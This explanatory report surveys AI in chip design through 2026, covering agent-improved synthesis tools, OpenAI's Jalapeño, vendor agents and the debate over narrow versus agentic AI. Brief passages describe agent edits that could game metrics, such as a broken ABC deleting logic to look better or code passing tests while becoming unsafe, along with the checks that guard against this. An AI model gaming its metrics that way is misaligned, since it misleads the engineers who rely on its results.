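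Agents still struggle with geometry when they have to repair a layout in detail. Liu and colleagues describe drcAgent, a vision-language model trained further with feedback from Calibre, a commercial checker. It repaired 76% of violations of first-tier rules, 60% for the second tier and 25% for the third. Another study in the survey found that agents handled small, regular cases well but did much worse as designs grew and more rules interacted.

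### Rewriting the engine

A general model can also improve an engine's algorithm once, after which the engine runs without the model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, made this approach well known. It has language models propose many versions of a piece of code, tests each one automatically and builds on the best. AlphaEvolve also rewrote the Verilog of an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's AI chip, to remove unneeded bits. Google's designers checked and adopted the change, but conventional synthesis tools had independently found the same saving, so the rewrite may have done little for the finished chip.

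In *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, Yu and Ren (2026) applied the method to the whole of ABC, an open-source logic synthesis program that Yosys calls when it runs the `abc` line in the counter's script. Finding the best possible circuit is too slow for large designs, so ABC relies on rules of thumb that experts have written over two decades. Their version of ABC has about 1.2 million lines of C, while AlphaEvolve had worked on pieces of a few hundred lines.

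All of their agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A planning agent chose what to change, and three coding agents each worked on one part of ABC: the order of the optimisation steps, the simplification of logic, or the choice of cells. In every cycle, the system went through these steps:

1. The agents edit the C code and compile it.
2. An equivalence checker tests whether the new ABC still produces circuits that behave like the originals.
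3. The new version synthesises all the benchmark circuits in eight different ways.
4. The system keeps changes that improve the results and usually undoes those that make them worse.

The equivalence check has to come before the measurement, because a faulty version of ABC could delete logic that the circuit needs, and the smaller circuit would look like a great improvement.

Yu and Ren score the results by area multiplied by delay, so lower is better. Their baseline, set at 1.00, is a version of ABC that already included several algorithms from earlier research.

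| Version of ABC | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ABC | 1.21 |
| With earlier research added (baseline) | 1.00 |
| Agents improve the order of steps only | 0.962 |
| Agents improve the logic simplification only | 0.957 |
| Agents improve the choice of cells only | 0.988 |
| Agents improve all three | 0.917 |

The agents improved the baseline by 8.3%. Researchers' existing algorithms had made a larger improvement, lowering the score from 1.21 to 1.00. The search and the final scoring seem to have used the same groups of benchmark circuits, so the gain could be smaller on unfamiliar circuits. Yu and Ren measured the circuits after synthesis, so some of the improvement might disappear in the layout.

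Still, 8.3% is a substantial gain for a mature program, and the model was cheap to use. Its tokens cost about $2,400, more than half of which was spent studying the existing code before the first change. Each cycle after that cost $60 to $80 in tokens and took two to three hours on 87 servers. These figures don't include the cost of the servers.

The agents did best when they adjusted thresholds or extended methods that ABC already had. When they tried entirely new algorithms, their code more often failed to compile, crashed or produced wrong circuits. Yu and Ren, who had also written an ABC tutorial for the agents, conclude that such agents work well only with enough expert knowledge to guide them.

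MappingEvolve, another system in Liu and colleagues' survey, used a language model to rewrite only the code that chooses cells. It reduced area by 10.04% compared with ABC and by 7.93% compared with mockturtle, another open-source synthesis program. These figures cover only area, so they don't show whether MappingEvolve did better than Yu and Ren's agents.

An improved ABC is as narrow as the original, since it only synthesises logic and gives repeatable results without calling a language model. But the improvement came from a general model, so a company could sell a narrow tool and still depend on general AI to keep it competitive. A limit on the tools that chip designers use would not affect that dependence. A learned optimiser like DSO.ai can't improve a tool in the same way, because it can change an engine's settings but not its code.

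Researchers have begun to do the same with OpenROAD, where they judge a change by its effect on the physical design. The system in *Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents* (2026) first writes short notes on each part of the program, starting with the smallest functions. A planning agent then searches these notes and the research literature for ideas. Ghose and colleagues report that agents working on OpenROAD's code have shortened wires, reduced power and allowed faster clocks on several designs. They also warn that a change can improve all these figures and still make the program unsafe in ways that the tests don't reveal. For some changes, the agent therefore has to state a property that the new code must preserve, and the system accepts the change only if a proof checker confirms that the code preserves it.

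## 2026: whole chips designed with general models

Most evidence so far concerns one kind of task at a time, but in 2026 three companies reported that general models had helped with a whole chip. OpenAI credited its models with speeding up the design of Jalapeño, an AI accelerator it made with Broadcom. Anthropic described a small team that uses Claude to design the company's own chip, and the start-up Verkor reported that its agent had built a processor from a short specification. All three companies described their own technology, and Jalapeño is the only one of the chips that outsiders have seen running.

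### How long Jalapeño took

Jalapeño is a chip made for inference, which means running models that are already trained. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 24 June and said the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months. The company believes this is the fastest development cycle ever for an advanced high-performance chip of its kind.

The nine-month figure depends on the starting point. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live account of OpenAI's talk in August, counts from the first RTL and dates the architecture concept to late 2024. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis after a visit to OpenAI's laboratory, puts the tape-out in November 2025, about 16 months after OpenAI began hiring the team. OpenAI began working with Broadcom even earlier, over 18 months before October 2025, according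 to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Broadcom to co-develop 10GW of custom AI chips*.

| Starting point | Approximate date | Time to tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| Work with Broadcom begins | April 2024 or earlier | At least 19 months |
| OpenAI starts hiring the team | Mid-2024 | About 16 months |
| Architecture concept | Late 2024 | About a year |
| First RTL | February 2025 | Nine months |

Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, a consultancy article written with AI support, describes 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out as fast for a chip of this class. OpenAI took about a year over the same stages for Jalapeño, which is 1.5 to 2 times as fast. Comparing the nine months in the title with 18 to 24 months would exaggerate the difference.

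### What OpenAI's models did

OpenAI attributes the speed to close collaboration between its hardware and software teams, Broadcom's experience, and the use of its own models for "parts of the design and optimization process". It doesn't say how much time each saved. Tom's Hardware wrote in June that it was unclear whether the companies had used AI extensively (*Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*).

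In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reported that AI had explored different implementations, shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying, and improved the arithmetic circuits. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, said at a Synopsys event that each engineer can start "hundreds" of agents that work overnight on verification, timing repair and area, as quoted by Futurum Group. The agents read the logs, look for the cause of a problem, and change parameters and tool flows. By this description, EDA engines still did the computing, while the agents operated them and chose their settings, which is the task DSO.ai was built for.

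The only figures for AI's contribution to the hardware are for arithmetic circuits. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI had reduced the area of the matrix engine, which does most of the multiplication in a language model, by 10%, and the area of the SIMD units, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, by 8%. The talk also included a 56% gain over a human baseline on a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers, though ServeTheHome doesn't record whether this was area, power or speed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described "massive area reductions" in components that people had already optimised, according to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*. He said human designers would have needed weeks to find the same improvements.

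A large gain on a small circuit shrinks when measured over the whole chip. If the matrix engines filled a third of the chip, for example, making them 10% smaller would save about 3% of its area. That could still be useful because the designers can fill the space with more computing units, and OpenAI says it fit in more computing power this way.

These figures also depend on the baseline. OpenAI did not specify the manufacturing, voltage and temperature conditions for its comparison, and the original blocks may have been early drafts. Conventional synthesis tools might have found some of the savings on their own, as they did with AlphaEvolve's change to Google's TPU. A convincing test would run the human and AI versions through the same engines with the same constraints and compare them after routing.

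The shorter verification cycle may have mattered more than the smaller circuits. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI made major changes up to the day of the RTL freeze, the point after which designers normally change the code only to fix faults. Engineers usually have to repeat much of the verification after a late change. If agents can do this overnight, designers can keep improving the architecture for longer. OpenAI has not published how many faults the agents found or missed, so it is hard to judge how safe the late changes were.

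It is also uncertain how general the models were. In June OpenAI wrote that the models it serves to users were helping to improve its infrastructure, but the August talk described an internal model used with XLS, a hardware language much less common than Verilog. OpenAI could have trained that model further on hardware, which would make it closer to ChipNeMo than to ChatGPT. Shan and colleagues name GPT-5.6 Sol among the models behind the chip, but that model came out in 2026, after the first tape-out. OpenAI credits "earlier generations" with the design work.

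### What people and Broadcom did

OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed its knowledge of connectivity and other areas, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Broadcom also handled what OpenAI calls silicon implementation, a term that usually covers physical design, and Celestica worked on the boards and racks. This division of labour matters because general agents have struggled most with physical design in published tests. Ho's agents did some timing repair, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the agents took Jalapeño from RTL to layout without Broadcom's engineers.

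Shan and colleagues take the short schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design. They also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and an excellent team, and any of these could explain much of the speed. Futurum Group adds that Broadcom had spent a decade developing its packaging methods, partly on Google's TPUs, and suggests watching whether OpenAI's second chip arrives faster. A faster second chip would also be weak evidence, since the team will have more experience and an existing design to build on. Measuring the models' effect would require comparing similar projects with and without them, which no company is likely to pay for on a chip of this size.

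### Working silicon

Shan and colleagues watched Jalapeño run their firm's benchmark in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that its answers on a mathematics test were about as accurate as those from Nvidia's chips. OpenAI reports that, on three open-weight models, Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. OpenAI supplied all the figures, and Shan and colleagues did not run the full set of tests. They consider Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin a fairer comparison because it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño. Using published results for Vera Rubin, they found Jalapeño ahead on output per unit of power and about level on cost.

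These are good results for a company's first chip, but they don't measure how much the models contributed to the design. OpenAI's best-documented use of AI was in writing software for the chip after it had been manufactured. AI-written kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chip, ran selected parts of one language model 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than kernels written by human experts.

The November 2025 design also wasn't final. A revised version was already at the factory in August, with about 25% better performance per watt according to Shan and colleagues. The computing speed OpenAI listed in its talk is for this revision, so OpenAI will probably use the revision in its data centres. OpenAI plans to begin deployment by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect production to increase gradually over 2027, with most of the chips coming late in the year. The summary at the top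 of OpenAI's June announcement, which gives nine months "from design to production", is therefore misleading.

### Anthropic's team of 15

Anthropic started later. *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team* (Wang, 2026) reported on 6 August that the company was assembling a group to design chips for Claude because of a processor shortage. A day later, *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) described an inference chip and named Samsung as the reported manufacturer. Later that month, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (Axios, 2026) noted that Anthropic had confirmed its plan to build its own chip design effort.

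The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors* made the claim about Claude public in the autumn. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026) reported on 4 November that a team of 15 was using Claude for engineering and design tasks, and that the engineers thought it could make chip design faster than at Nvidia and AMD.

The engineers estimated both how long Nvidia and AMD take and how much time Claude could save, without measured times from equivalent projects. They may be well informed, since chip engineers often move between companies. But a team at an early stage hasn't yet met the problems that appear late in layout or after manufacture, so its forecast is likely to leave some of them out. Anthropic was also trying to attract investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files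 before selling shares to the public in the United States, is dated 26 October.

The team has only fifteen people, which is striking but hard to interpret. According to the survey figures on verification, an average chip project has about 26 design and verification engineers at its peak, and a large AI accelerator presumably needs many more. Claude could be doing the work of dozens of engineers. The team could also still be hiring, or leaving much of the work to a partner, as OpenAI did with Broadcom. EconoTimes mentions no tape-out or finished chip, so the estimate can't be tested yet.

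According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*, Anthropic told investors that Claude Mythos Preview did the software work to run one Anthropic model on AMD's chips in about three days, almost without human help. Anthropic says such work used to take six to 12 months, a claimed speed-up of 60 to 120 times. The three days cover only the work needed to process prompts, and the six-to-12-month figure comes from Anthropic's past experience with other chips rather than a side-by-side test.

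Even if the figure is right, similar results are unlikely in chip design, because a layout can take days to produce and a new chip has no earlier version to copy. A kernel, by contrast, can run within seconds of being written, and an existing version on another chip shows what the answer should be.

### Design Conductor

Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, reportedly took a short specification and designed a processor for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. This claim gives the model the largest role of the three, because a short specification leaves most design decisions to the agent. In Chip-Chat, three years earlier, GPT-4 needed an expert's guidance throughout.

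A small RISC-V processor is also much easier to check than an AI accelerator, because engineers can compare its RTL with a reference simulator, instruction by instruction. Checking whether it would reach its intended speed requires a timing check on the routed layout, and only a manufactured chip can confirm that it works correctly at that speed. A claim that an agent "built a processor" could refer to the RTL, the routed layout or the manufactured chip.

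Success on this task wouldn't show that an agent could design a chip like Jalapeño. The RISC-V standard is public and precise, and a general model has probably seen many open-source processors that follow it. OpenAI's team had no such document to work from, and said at the August talk that Jalapeño's specification took shape during the design work.

In independent tests by Deng, Chen and colleagues, general coding agents had trouble taking PicoRV32, another small RISC-V processor, through commercial layout tools. Verkor may have solved this with a better harness, but the start-up was reporting on its own product, and its result shouldn't outweigh these tests until an outside team has repeated it.

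### Why a fivefold gain doesn't make a project five times faster

Claims about whole chips often start from a large gain on one kind of work. Suppose a project takes 20 months, of which RTL and verification take 12, and agents make those two steps five times faster. The 12 months become 2.4, but the other eight stay the same:

12 / 5 + 8 = 10.4 months

The project is then 1.9 times faster (20 / 10.4), not five times. The next table shows the results of other gains on the same 12 months.

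| Speed-up of RTL and verification | Length of project | Speed-up of project |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 14 months | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 10.4 months | 1.9 |
| 10 times | 9.2 months | 2.2 |
| No time at all | 8 months | 2.5 |

To finish this project in nine months through faster RTL and verification alone, the agents would have to do 12 months' work in one. It would be easier to shorten the other eight months too. If agents halved those by starting layout runs overnight and reading the reports before the engineers arrived, the project would take 6.4 months (2.4 for RTL and verification and 4 for the rest), which is 3.1 times faster.

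The calculation assumes that the steps follow one another. In practice, engineers begin the layout during verification, so finishing verification early saves no time if everyone must still wait for the layout. The calculation also leaves out the time after tape-out. For Jalapeño, about 14 months separate the first tape-out from the start of the production increase in 2027, including manufacture, testing and the revision. Adding 14 months to the example gives 34 months without AI and 24.4 with the fivefold gain, so the company would get its chips in quantity only 1.4 times as fast.

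## Autumn 2026: tool vendors choose between frontier and specialist models

OpenAI and Anthropic could use their own models to design their chips. Most chip companies have no such models and will probably buy agents from the vendors of their EDA engines. In autumn 2026, two of the three dominant vendors announced new models for these agents. On 30 September, Synopsys and OpenAI said they would train a frontier model to use Synopsys's engines. On 26 October, Cadence launched a set of specialist models built partly on Nemotron, NVIDIA's open-weight family. The two approaches overlap, since Cadence also uses frontier models and Synopsys was training Nemotron by December.

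### How the vendors' agents work

The agents from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens use the same loop as the RTL agents, in which a language model plans the work and EDA engines compute the results. Tom's Hardware names Xcelium, Questa, Calibre and Fusion Compiler among the engines that check the model's proposals. A design is finished only when it passes their checks.

Synopsys's agents, called AgentEngineers, run on a platform called Autopilot. Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* describes three layers. At the top, an AgentEngineer takes a broad goal, such as verifying a block, and divides it into tasks. Task agents do the individual jobs, such as filling coverage gaps, and engineers can also call them directly. The engines at the bottom do the requested work but don't set goals.

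When tests fail, one agent reads the logs, groups similar errors, forms a hypothesis and checks the waveforms to confirm it. It then rewrites part of the RTL to test the repair and gives the engineers a list of the fixes. This resembles the waveform search in the accumulator example, except that the agent starts from many failures at once.

Customers choose which language model Autopilot uses. It can be a commercial model, an open-weight model or one the customer has trained further, running in the cloud or on the customer's own machines. Synopsys's agents also have "privileged APIs", according to *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*, the company's announcement as republished by Design & Reuse. Presumably, these connect directly to the engines and are unavailable to outside agents. Synopsys attributes its agents' lower token use partly to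 these APIs.

Cadence's agent for RTL, verification and debugging, ChipStack, is named after the Seattle start-up that developed it, which Cadence bought in November 2025. Two related agents, InnoStack and ViraStack, handle physical design and analog circuits. According to Evertiq's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design* (2026), the June version of ChipStack uses Nemotron models inside OpenShell, NVIDIA software that restricts what an agent can do. It is also compatible with Codex and Claude Code.

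Siemens's Questa One Agentic Toolkit relies most openly on general coding agents. Its five agents write RTL, check it for suspicious code, check signals that pass between clocks, plan verification and debug. Engineers can use them from Claude Code, Cursor or Siemens's own Fuse system.

Cadence and Synopsys both claim "Level 5" autonomy, but each company wrote its own scale. Rob Knoth of Cadence told Tom's Hardware that the company's demonstration was "bounded Level 5 in one domain" and put most of its agents at an advanced Level 4. Anand Thiruvengadam of Synopsys says people will still set the limits and approve the crucial steps. Knowing when an agent stops retrying and asks an engineer for help would be more useful than knowing its level, but no vendor has explained this.

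### Speed claims

The table gives the main speed claims that Tom's Hardware collected. Nobody independent of the vendors and their customers has tested any of them.

| Company | Claimed gain | Work covered | Compared with | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Over 40 times faster | One round of RTL validation | A typical five-week round | Cadence; measurer not stated |
| Altera, using ChipStack | About 10 times "in some areas" | Verification effort | Not stated | Altera, in Cadence's release |
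| Synopsys | 2 times, up to 5 in some cases | Specification to verified RTL | A team working for four to six months | Synopsys |
| Synopsys | Up to 50 times faster | Reaching validated RTL | Its own flow without agents | Synopsys |
| Synopsys | 25% to 40% | Debugging time | Not stated | Synopsys, from early evaluations |
| Fujitsu, using Synopsys | 10% to 30% | Productivity in writing RTL | Engineers without the agents | Fujitsu, in Synopsys's release |
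| Siemens | Over 10 times faster | Measuring the speed and power of library cells | Not stated | Siemens |

Cadence's claim of a 40-fold speedup is consistent with its claim of cutting five weeks to less than a day, since five weeks is 840 hours and a fortieth of that is 21 hours. But the speedup is for one round of validation, in which agents run hundreds of simulations at once, and a project includes much other work.

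The two largest Synopsys figures also cover different amounts of work. The company claims a speedup of up to 50 times for reaching validated RTL from its ordinary flow, but typically only 2 times for the whole job from specification to verified RTL. At the lower rate, the team would need two to three months instead of four to six. The smaller figure dates from March and the larger from July, so better agents may explain part of the gap. The smaller figure is still more useful for planning a project because it covers more of the work.

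In its September announcement, Synopsys attributes the 50-fold gain and a 30% rise in productivity to "market leaders". Tom's Hardware found that the 50-fold gain came from Synopsys's own work with NVIDIA, measured against its own workflows, and that 30% is the top of Fujitsu's range. Fujitsu's range is probably the most informative figure in the table because it comes from a customer and includes the disappointing cases as well as the best one.

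Vendors publish fewer figures for physical design, but the chairman of Empyrean, China's largest EDA vendor, said that its agent had cut one layout task from four weeks to one week.

### GPT-Synopsys

In November 2023, Synopsys announced Copilot, an assistant that used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud (Synopsys, 2023). Copilot connected existing models to Synopsys's products, whereas the new agreement lets OpenAI train a model on the company's engines.

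Design & Reuse's *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys* reproduces the companies' announcement of the terms. OpenAI licenses Synopsys's engines to develop the model and will host it. Customers will buy the computing, the model and the engine licences as one service, which they can connect to their own agent harnesses or use through Autopilot. CNA's *Synopsys, OpenAI strike deal to develop AI model for chip design work* adds that OpenAI pays a subscription fee for the training, and that the two companies will divide revenue according to how much the model improves a customer's chip. Some chip companies have begun early trials, but Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, found no release date or price.

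An unmodified model gets its information about an engine from the public text it was trained on and from what the harness puts in the prompt. If the model gives Synopsys's IC Compiler II an option that works only in OpenROAD, the engine rejects the command and the agent can look up the correct command. The correction stays in the prompt for the rest of the session, but unless someone saves it as a skill, the model can make the same mistake in the next session.

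Training on the engine changes the model's parameters. If the model tries thousands of scripts during training and the process rewards the ones that work, the model becomes likely to choose the correct option on its first try. The unmodified GPT-5.5 failed more than half of the IC Compiler II tasks in PDAGENT-BENCH, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

Choosing among several legal commands to fix a layout problem is harder than getting the syntax right, which a good manual can mostly supply. If wires are too crowded around a memory, an engineer could move the memory, spread out the cells or change the floorplan, and each choice affects timing and power differently. Engineers learn from years of runs which choice is likely to work. OpenAI and Synopsys want the model to learn this by running the engines, reading the results and improving the design over many rounds. DSO.ai also learns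 from repeated runs, but it can only choose values, while a language model could also read the error messages and rewrite the script.

The announcement includes no test results and doesn't describe the training method. The case for GPT-Synopsys therefore rests on a plausible mechanism and earlier evidence that training on tool feedback helps. The size of the benefit can't be estimated until someone compares the trained model with the same model before that training, connected to the tools through a good harness.

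Synopsys's chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, said the agreement won't take sales from the company's existing business. This is plausible, because an agent that explores hundreds of alternatives runs the engines far more often than a person would. Ghazi also said that the conventional engines will still check the model's work before sign-off. The revenue sharing may be harder to arrange. To pay for an improvement in a chip, the companies must estimate how good the chip would have been without the model. The model's improvement would look much larger if measured against a rough first layout than against an experienced engineer's final version.

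### Maestro

Cadence's Maestro is a group of models in several sizes. Cadence says it includes language models further trained in chip design, "trained decision models" and agent skills that improve with use. The language models drive ChipStack, InnoStack and the company's other agents.

Cadence trains them by reinforcement learning, using its own engines' measurements as the reward. Cadence hasn't published its exact method, but a common one compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose a model tries four ways to repair a block's timing, and the total negative slack afterwards is −40, −25, −60 and −15 nanoseconds. The average is −35. Training makes the choices that led to −25 and −15 more likely and the choices that led to −40 and −60 less likely. The further a result is from the average, the larger the change.

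Google's placer also learned from a reward, but its actions were limited to grid cells. Maestro's language models start with general knowledge of English and code, so the same kind of training can cover scripts, RTL and reports. Cadence calls the process "recursive self-improvement". Here the phrase means training models on the checked results of their own attempts, as reinforcement learning normally does.

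Customers can run Maestro on Cadence's cloud, a public cloud or their own machines, and can train it further on their own designs. They can still use frontier models, because Cadence's agents can divide a job between Maestro, open-weight models and commercial ones. Paul Cunningham of Cadence told CNA that the company is pursuing open and closed models equally and that its plan includes working with commercial laboratories.

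The first models were due to reach selected customers in the last quarter of 2026. In its October results, Cadence (2026) reported several Maestro deployments under way and more than 100 active customer engagements for its agents. An engagement can be anything from a trial to regular use, so these numbers are better evidence of customer interest than of outcomes.

### What the 30% refers to

Cadence claims "up to 30%" better quality of results and up to five times greater token efficiency than a general-purpose model. *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models* (Downing, 2026) reports that this model was the open-source one from which Maestro started, and that Cadence didn't name it. If so, the comparison shows that Cadence's training improved the original model, but not whether a customer would get better results from Maestro than from Claude or GPT. ChipNeMo similarly did better than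 LLaMA2, the model it was built from, even on tests where GPT-4 did better than both.

Downing and ETN's *Cadencen tekoäly oppii omista ratkaisuistaan*, a Finnish trade article, both point out that the announcement also doesn't specify how quality was measured. If quality means the share of tasks solved, a 30% improvement could raise it from 50% to either 65% or 80%, depending on whether the 30% is relative or in percentage points. If it means timing, the total negative slack might fall from 100 nanoseconds to 70, and the chip would still miss its target. A 30% reduction in the power of a finished chip would be extraordinary, but nothing in the announcement supports that reading.

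Cadence doesn't list the tasks either, and "up to" means 30% was the best case. It attributes the gains to a combination of training data, agents, engines and test programs, so the model may account for only part of them. In the RTL studies, changing the harness alone had large effects.

The token claim is easier to interpret but also incomplete. CNA reports it as cost-efficiency, but token savings translate into equal cost savings only if both models have the same price per token. A fivefold saving would also mean less if Cadence counted tokens per attempt and the model that used fewer tokens needed more attempts.

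### Synopsys trains Nemotron too

In July, Synopsys (2026) showed agents that used Nemotron. Around the start of December, Synopsys (2026) reported that it had used NVIDIA's reinforcement learning software to train a Nemotron model further for verification. With Synopsys's verification agent, the model was 11 times as token-efficient as a frontier model, and its pass rate for UVM coverage was 11% higher.

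This comparison is more useful than Cadence's because it names the kind of task and uses a frontier model as the baseline. But Synopsys doesn't name the frontier model, say how many designs it tested or explain whether both models worked inside the same agent. It ran the benchmark with NVIDIA, which makes Nemotron, and Prime Intellect, which helps others train models. The 11% could again be relative or in percentage points.

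The result is still believable, because ACE-RTL's specialist had also beaten larger general models on tasks close to its training, and filling coverage gaps is a repetitive job with a clear measure of success. But it is much weaker evidence of how well a specialist would handle an unusual bug or a new architecture, where a model can rely less on patterns from its training. Synopsys seems to expect such differences, since Autopilot can send each task to a different model. A small specialist could handle routine coverage work while a frontier model plans the verification of a new block.

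### Confidential designs

A chip company's RTL may be its most valuable property, and competitors could learn a great deal from it. The factory's rules and cell libraries are usually also confidential, so the company may need the factory's permission to send them to an outside server.

Customers of GPT-Synopsys rely mainly on contracts to protect their data. OpenAI and Synopsys promise not to train the model on the data, to encrypt it in storage and in transit, and to let customers control how long the service keeps it. This encryption protects against stolen disks and intercepted connections, but the model still has to process readable text on OpenAI's machines, so customers have to trust the company that operates them. OpenAI also designs its own chips, including Jalapeño, so a competitor might hesitate to send it an unfinished design under any contract.

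If a company runs Maestro on its own machines, its designs can stay there. NVIDIA competes with some of Cadence's customers, but their use of its open-weight model doesn't give it access to their data. Running the model in-house requires hardware and people to maintain it. A start-up that already keeps its designs in a public cloud may see little extra risk in a hosted model.

A customer can also train Maestro on its own old designs. ChipNeMo's largest gains came from this kind of private knowledge, and Cadence's customers could get similar gains without building the whole training system. However, the trained model might reproduce parts of those designs in its answers. The customer would have to guard the model as carefully as the RTL, and perhaps keep it from contractors who should see only one project.

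### The cost of a finished task

Token prices matter more with agents than they did in ChipNeMo's cost study, where engineers asked short questions. Downing says the cost of running agents has started to rise sharply, which helps explain why vendors now advertise token efficiency.

But a task also uses engine time, and some attempts fail. If an agent retries until it succeeds, and each attempt has the same chance of success, the average cost is

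cost per finished task = (tokens × price per token + engine cost) / success rate

Suppose a frontier model uses 2 million tokens per attempt at $10 per million and succeeds 80% of the time, while a specialist uses 400,000 tokens at $2 per million and succeeds 60% of the time. These invented numbers illustrate how the engine cost changes the comparison.

| Engine cost per attempt | Frontier model, per finished task | Specialist, per finished task |
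|---|---|---|
| $0 | $25.00 | $1.33 |
| $50 | $87.50 | $84.67 |
| $200 | $275.00 | $334.67 |

The specialist model costs about a twentieth as much as the frontier model when simulation is almost free, but the frontier model is cheaper when each attempt needs an expensive layout run, because it wastes fewer runs. Token efficiency should therefore matter most for small verification jobs, and accuracy for physical design. Cadence and Synopsys claim that their specialist models are more accurate as well as cheaper. If that is true, the specialist is the better choice in every row, so independent accuracy tests are more important than the token figures.

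The calculation also assumes that the agent recognises a failure. If a wrong result passes the checks, finding it later could cost more than anything in the table.

### Access to the engines

To train a model on tool feedback, a company needs to run the engines many times. If the training includes 10,000 layout attempts of 12 hours each, it takes 120,000 hours of engine time, or five days on 1,000 machines, each of which needs a licence. Cadence and Synopsys own their engines and can run as many copies as they have computers for. OpenAI needed an agreement with Synopsys and pays for it.

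Vendors are therefore in a strong position even if their models are weaker than those of the AI laboratories. They can charge others to train models on their tools, as Synopsys does, or reserve the tools for training their own models. But anyone can train a model on free engines such as OpenROAD and Yosys, and much of what it learned about timing and congestion would probably carry over to commercial tools, though the exact commands would not.

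Vendors have the same advantage over customers who build their own agents. Synopsys says an unnamed customer compared the two and found that Synopsys's agents needed half as many tokens for a task as the customer's own, which were built on commercial harnesses. An agent with a direct connection to the engine could easily use fewer tokens than one that has to read long log files.

### Dependence on one laboratory

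A company that builds its design process around a hosted model depends on the supplier for price and availability, as VeriGen's developers found when OpenAI withdrew Codex. A chip project can last more than a year, and a team may want to use the same model throughout so that any change in results comes from the design rather than a new model. An open-weight model guarantees this because the team keeps its own copy.

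Cunningham gave a related reason for Maestro's design, noting that there are more providers of AI models than vendors of chip-design software. Cadence can switch between many providers, while the providers have few vendors to work with. GPT-Synopsys ties customers to both OpenAI and Synopsys, though they can choose another model in Autopilot. Nemotron makes Cadence and Synopsys less dependent on a laboratory because NVIDIA can't take back the models it has released, but they will still need NVIDIA or another developer to keep releasing better ones.

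A specialist model also goes out of date when general models improve, as the early Verilog models did. Cadence would then have to train a newer base model, but it could reuse the tasks, the engines and the programs that grade the results. These may be more valuable than any one version of Maestro, because they would work just as well for training a commercial laboratory's frontier model if Cadence signed a deal to do so.

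## Can AI for chip design still be kept narrow?

Cadence and Synopsys made different choices in autumn 2026, but both start from general models. This seems to count against the hope that AI can improve chips while staying narrow. But people who argue for narrower AI mean different things by it, and the evidence from chip design weakens some versions of the hope much more than others.

### What the advocates of narrower AI want

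In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI can become extremely capable without any single system that does everything. Broad capability would come from many services with limited tasks, including one that develops new services. He divides AI research in the same way, into loosely connected tasks such as developing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and designing chips, and says that none of them "requires universal competence".

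A service with a limited task may still need broad knowledge. Drexler's example is translation, which takes in text and returns text. Knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering could improve the translation without giving the system any other task. Similarly, a Verilog service could be trained on many subjects and still have only the narrow task of turning a specification into code.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to stop companies from building AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He worries much less about a system like AlphaGo, which is very capable but only plays Go. His term "Tool AI" combines narrow AI, general-purpose AI at about human level and guaranteed human control, and one of his examples is advanced coding assistants. He compares self-improving AI to chip technology. Computers have long helped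 people design the next generation of chips, and he expects AI to help develop its successors far more directly.

Max Tegmark of MIT makes a broader argument about AI in general, which doesn't commit him to a view on chip tools. In a November 2024 talk, reported in Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do virtually all tasks better than people, "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". The Future of Life Institute, of which he is president, described his alternative as offering "the specific benefits of advanced AI, without the catastrophic risks".

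### Gwern's reply

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, responds to Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one but leaves the driving to a person. The essay gives two reasons why such tools will lose to agents that act for themselves.

One reason to let an AI system act instead of only advising is economic. People want results more than advice, and a person who has to approve every step slows the system down. If human checks take up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, speeding up the rest can never make it more than twice as fast. The other reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to work on a hard case. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players,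 and playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman level. Gwern also quotes a list by Google's Jeff Dean of places where programs could learn to make better decisions, including the physical placement of circuits and the selection of test cases for chips.

But an agent doesn't have to be general. AlphaGo is an agent that plays one game. DSO.ai and Google's placer are also agents in Gwern's sense, since they act, observe the result and learn from it, yet neither can read a specification. If Gwern is right, chip designers will prefer tools that run the engines on their own, but those tools won't necessarily need abilities unrelated to chip design.

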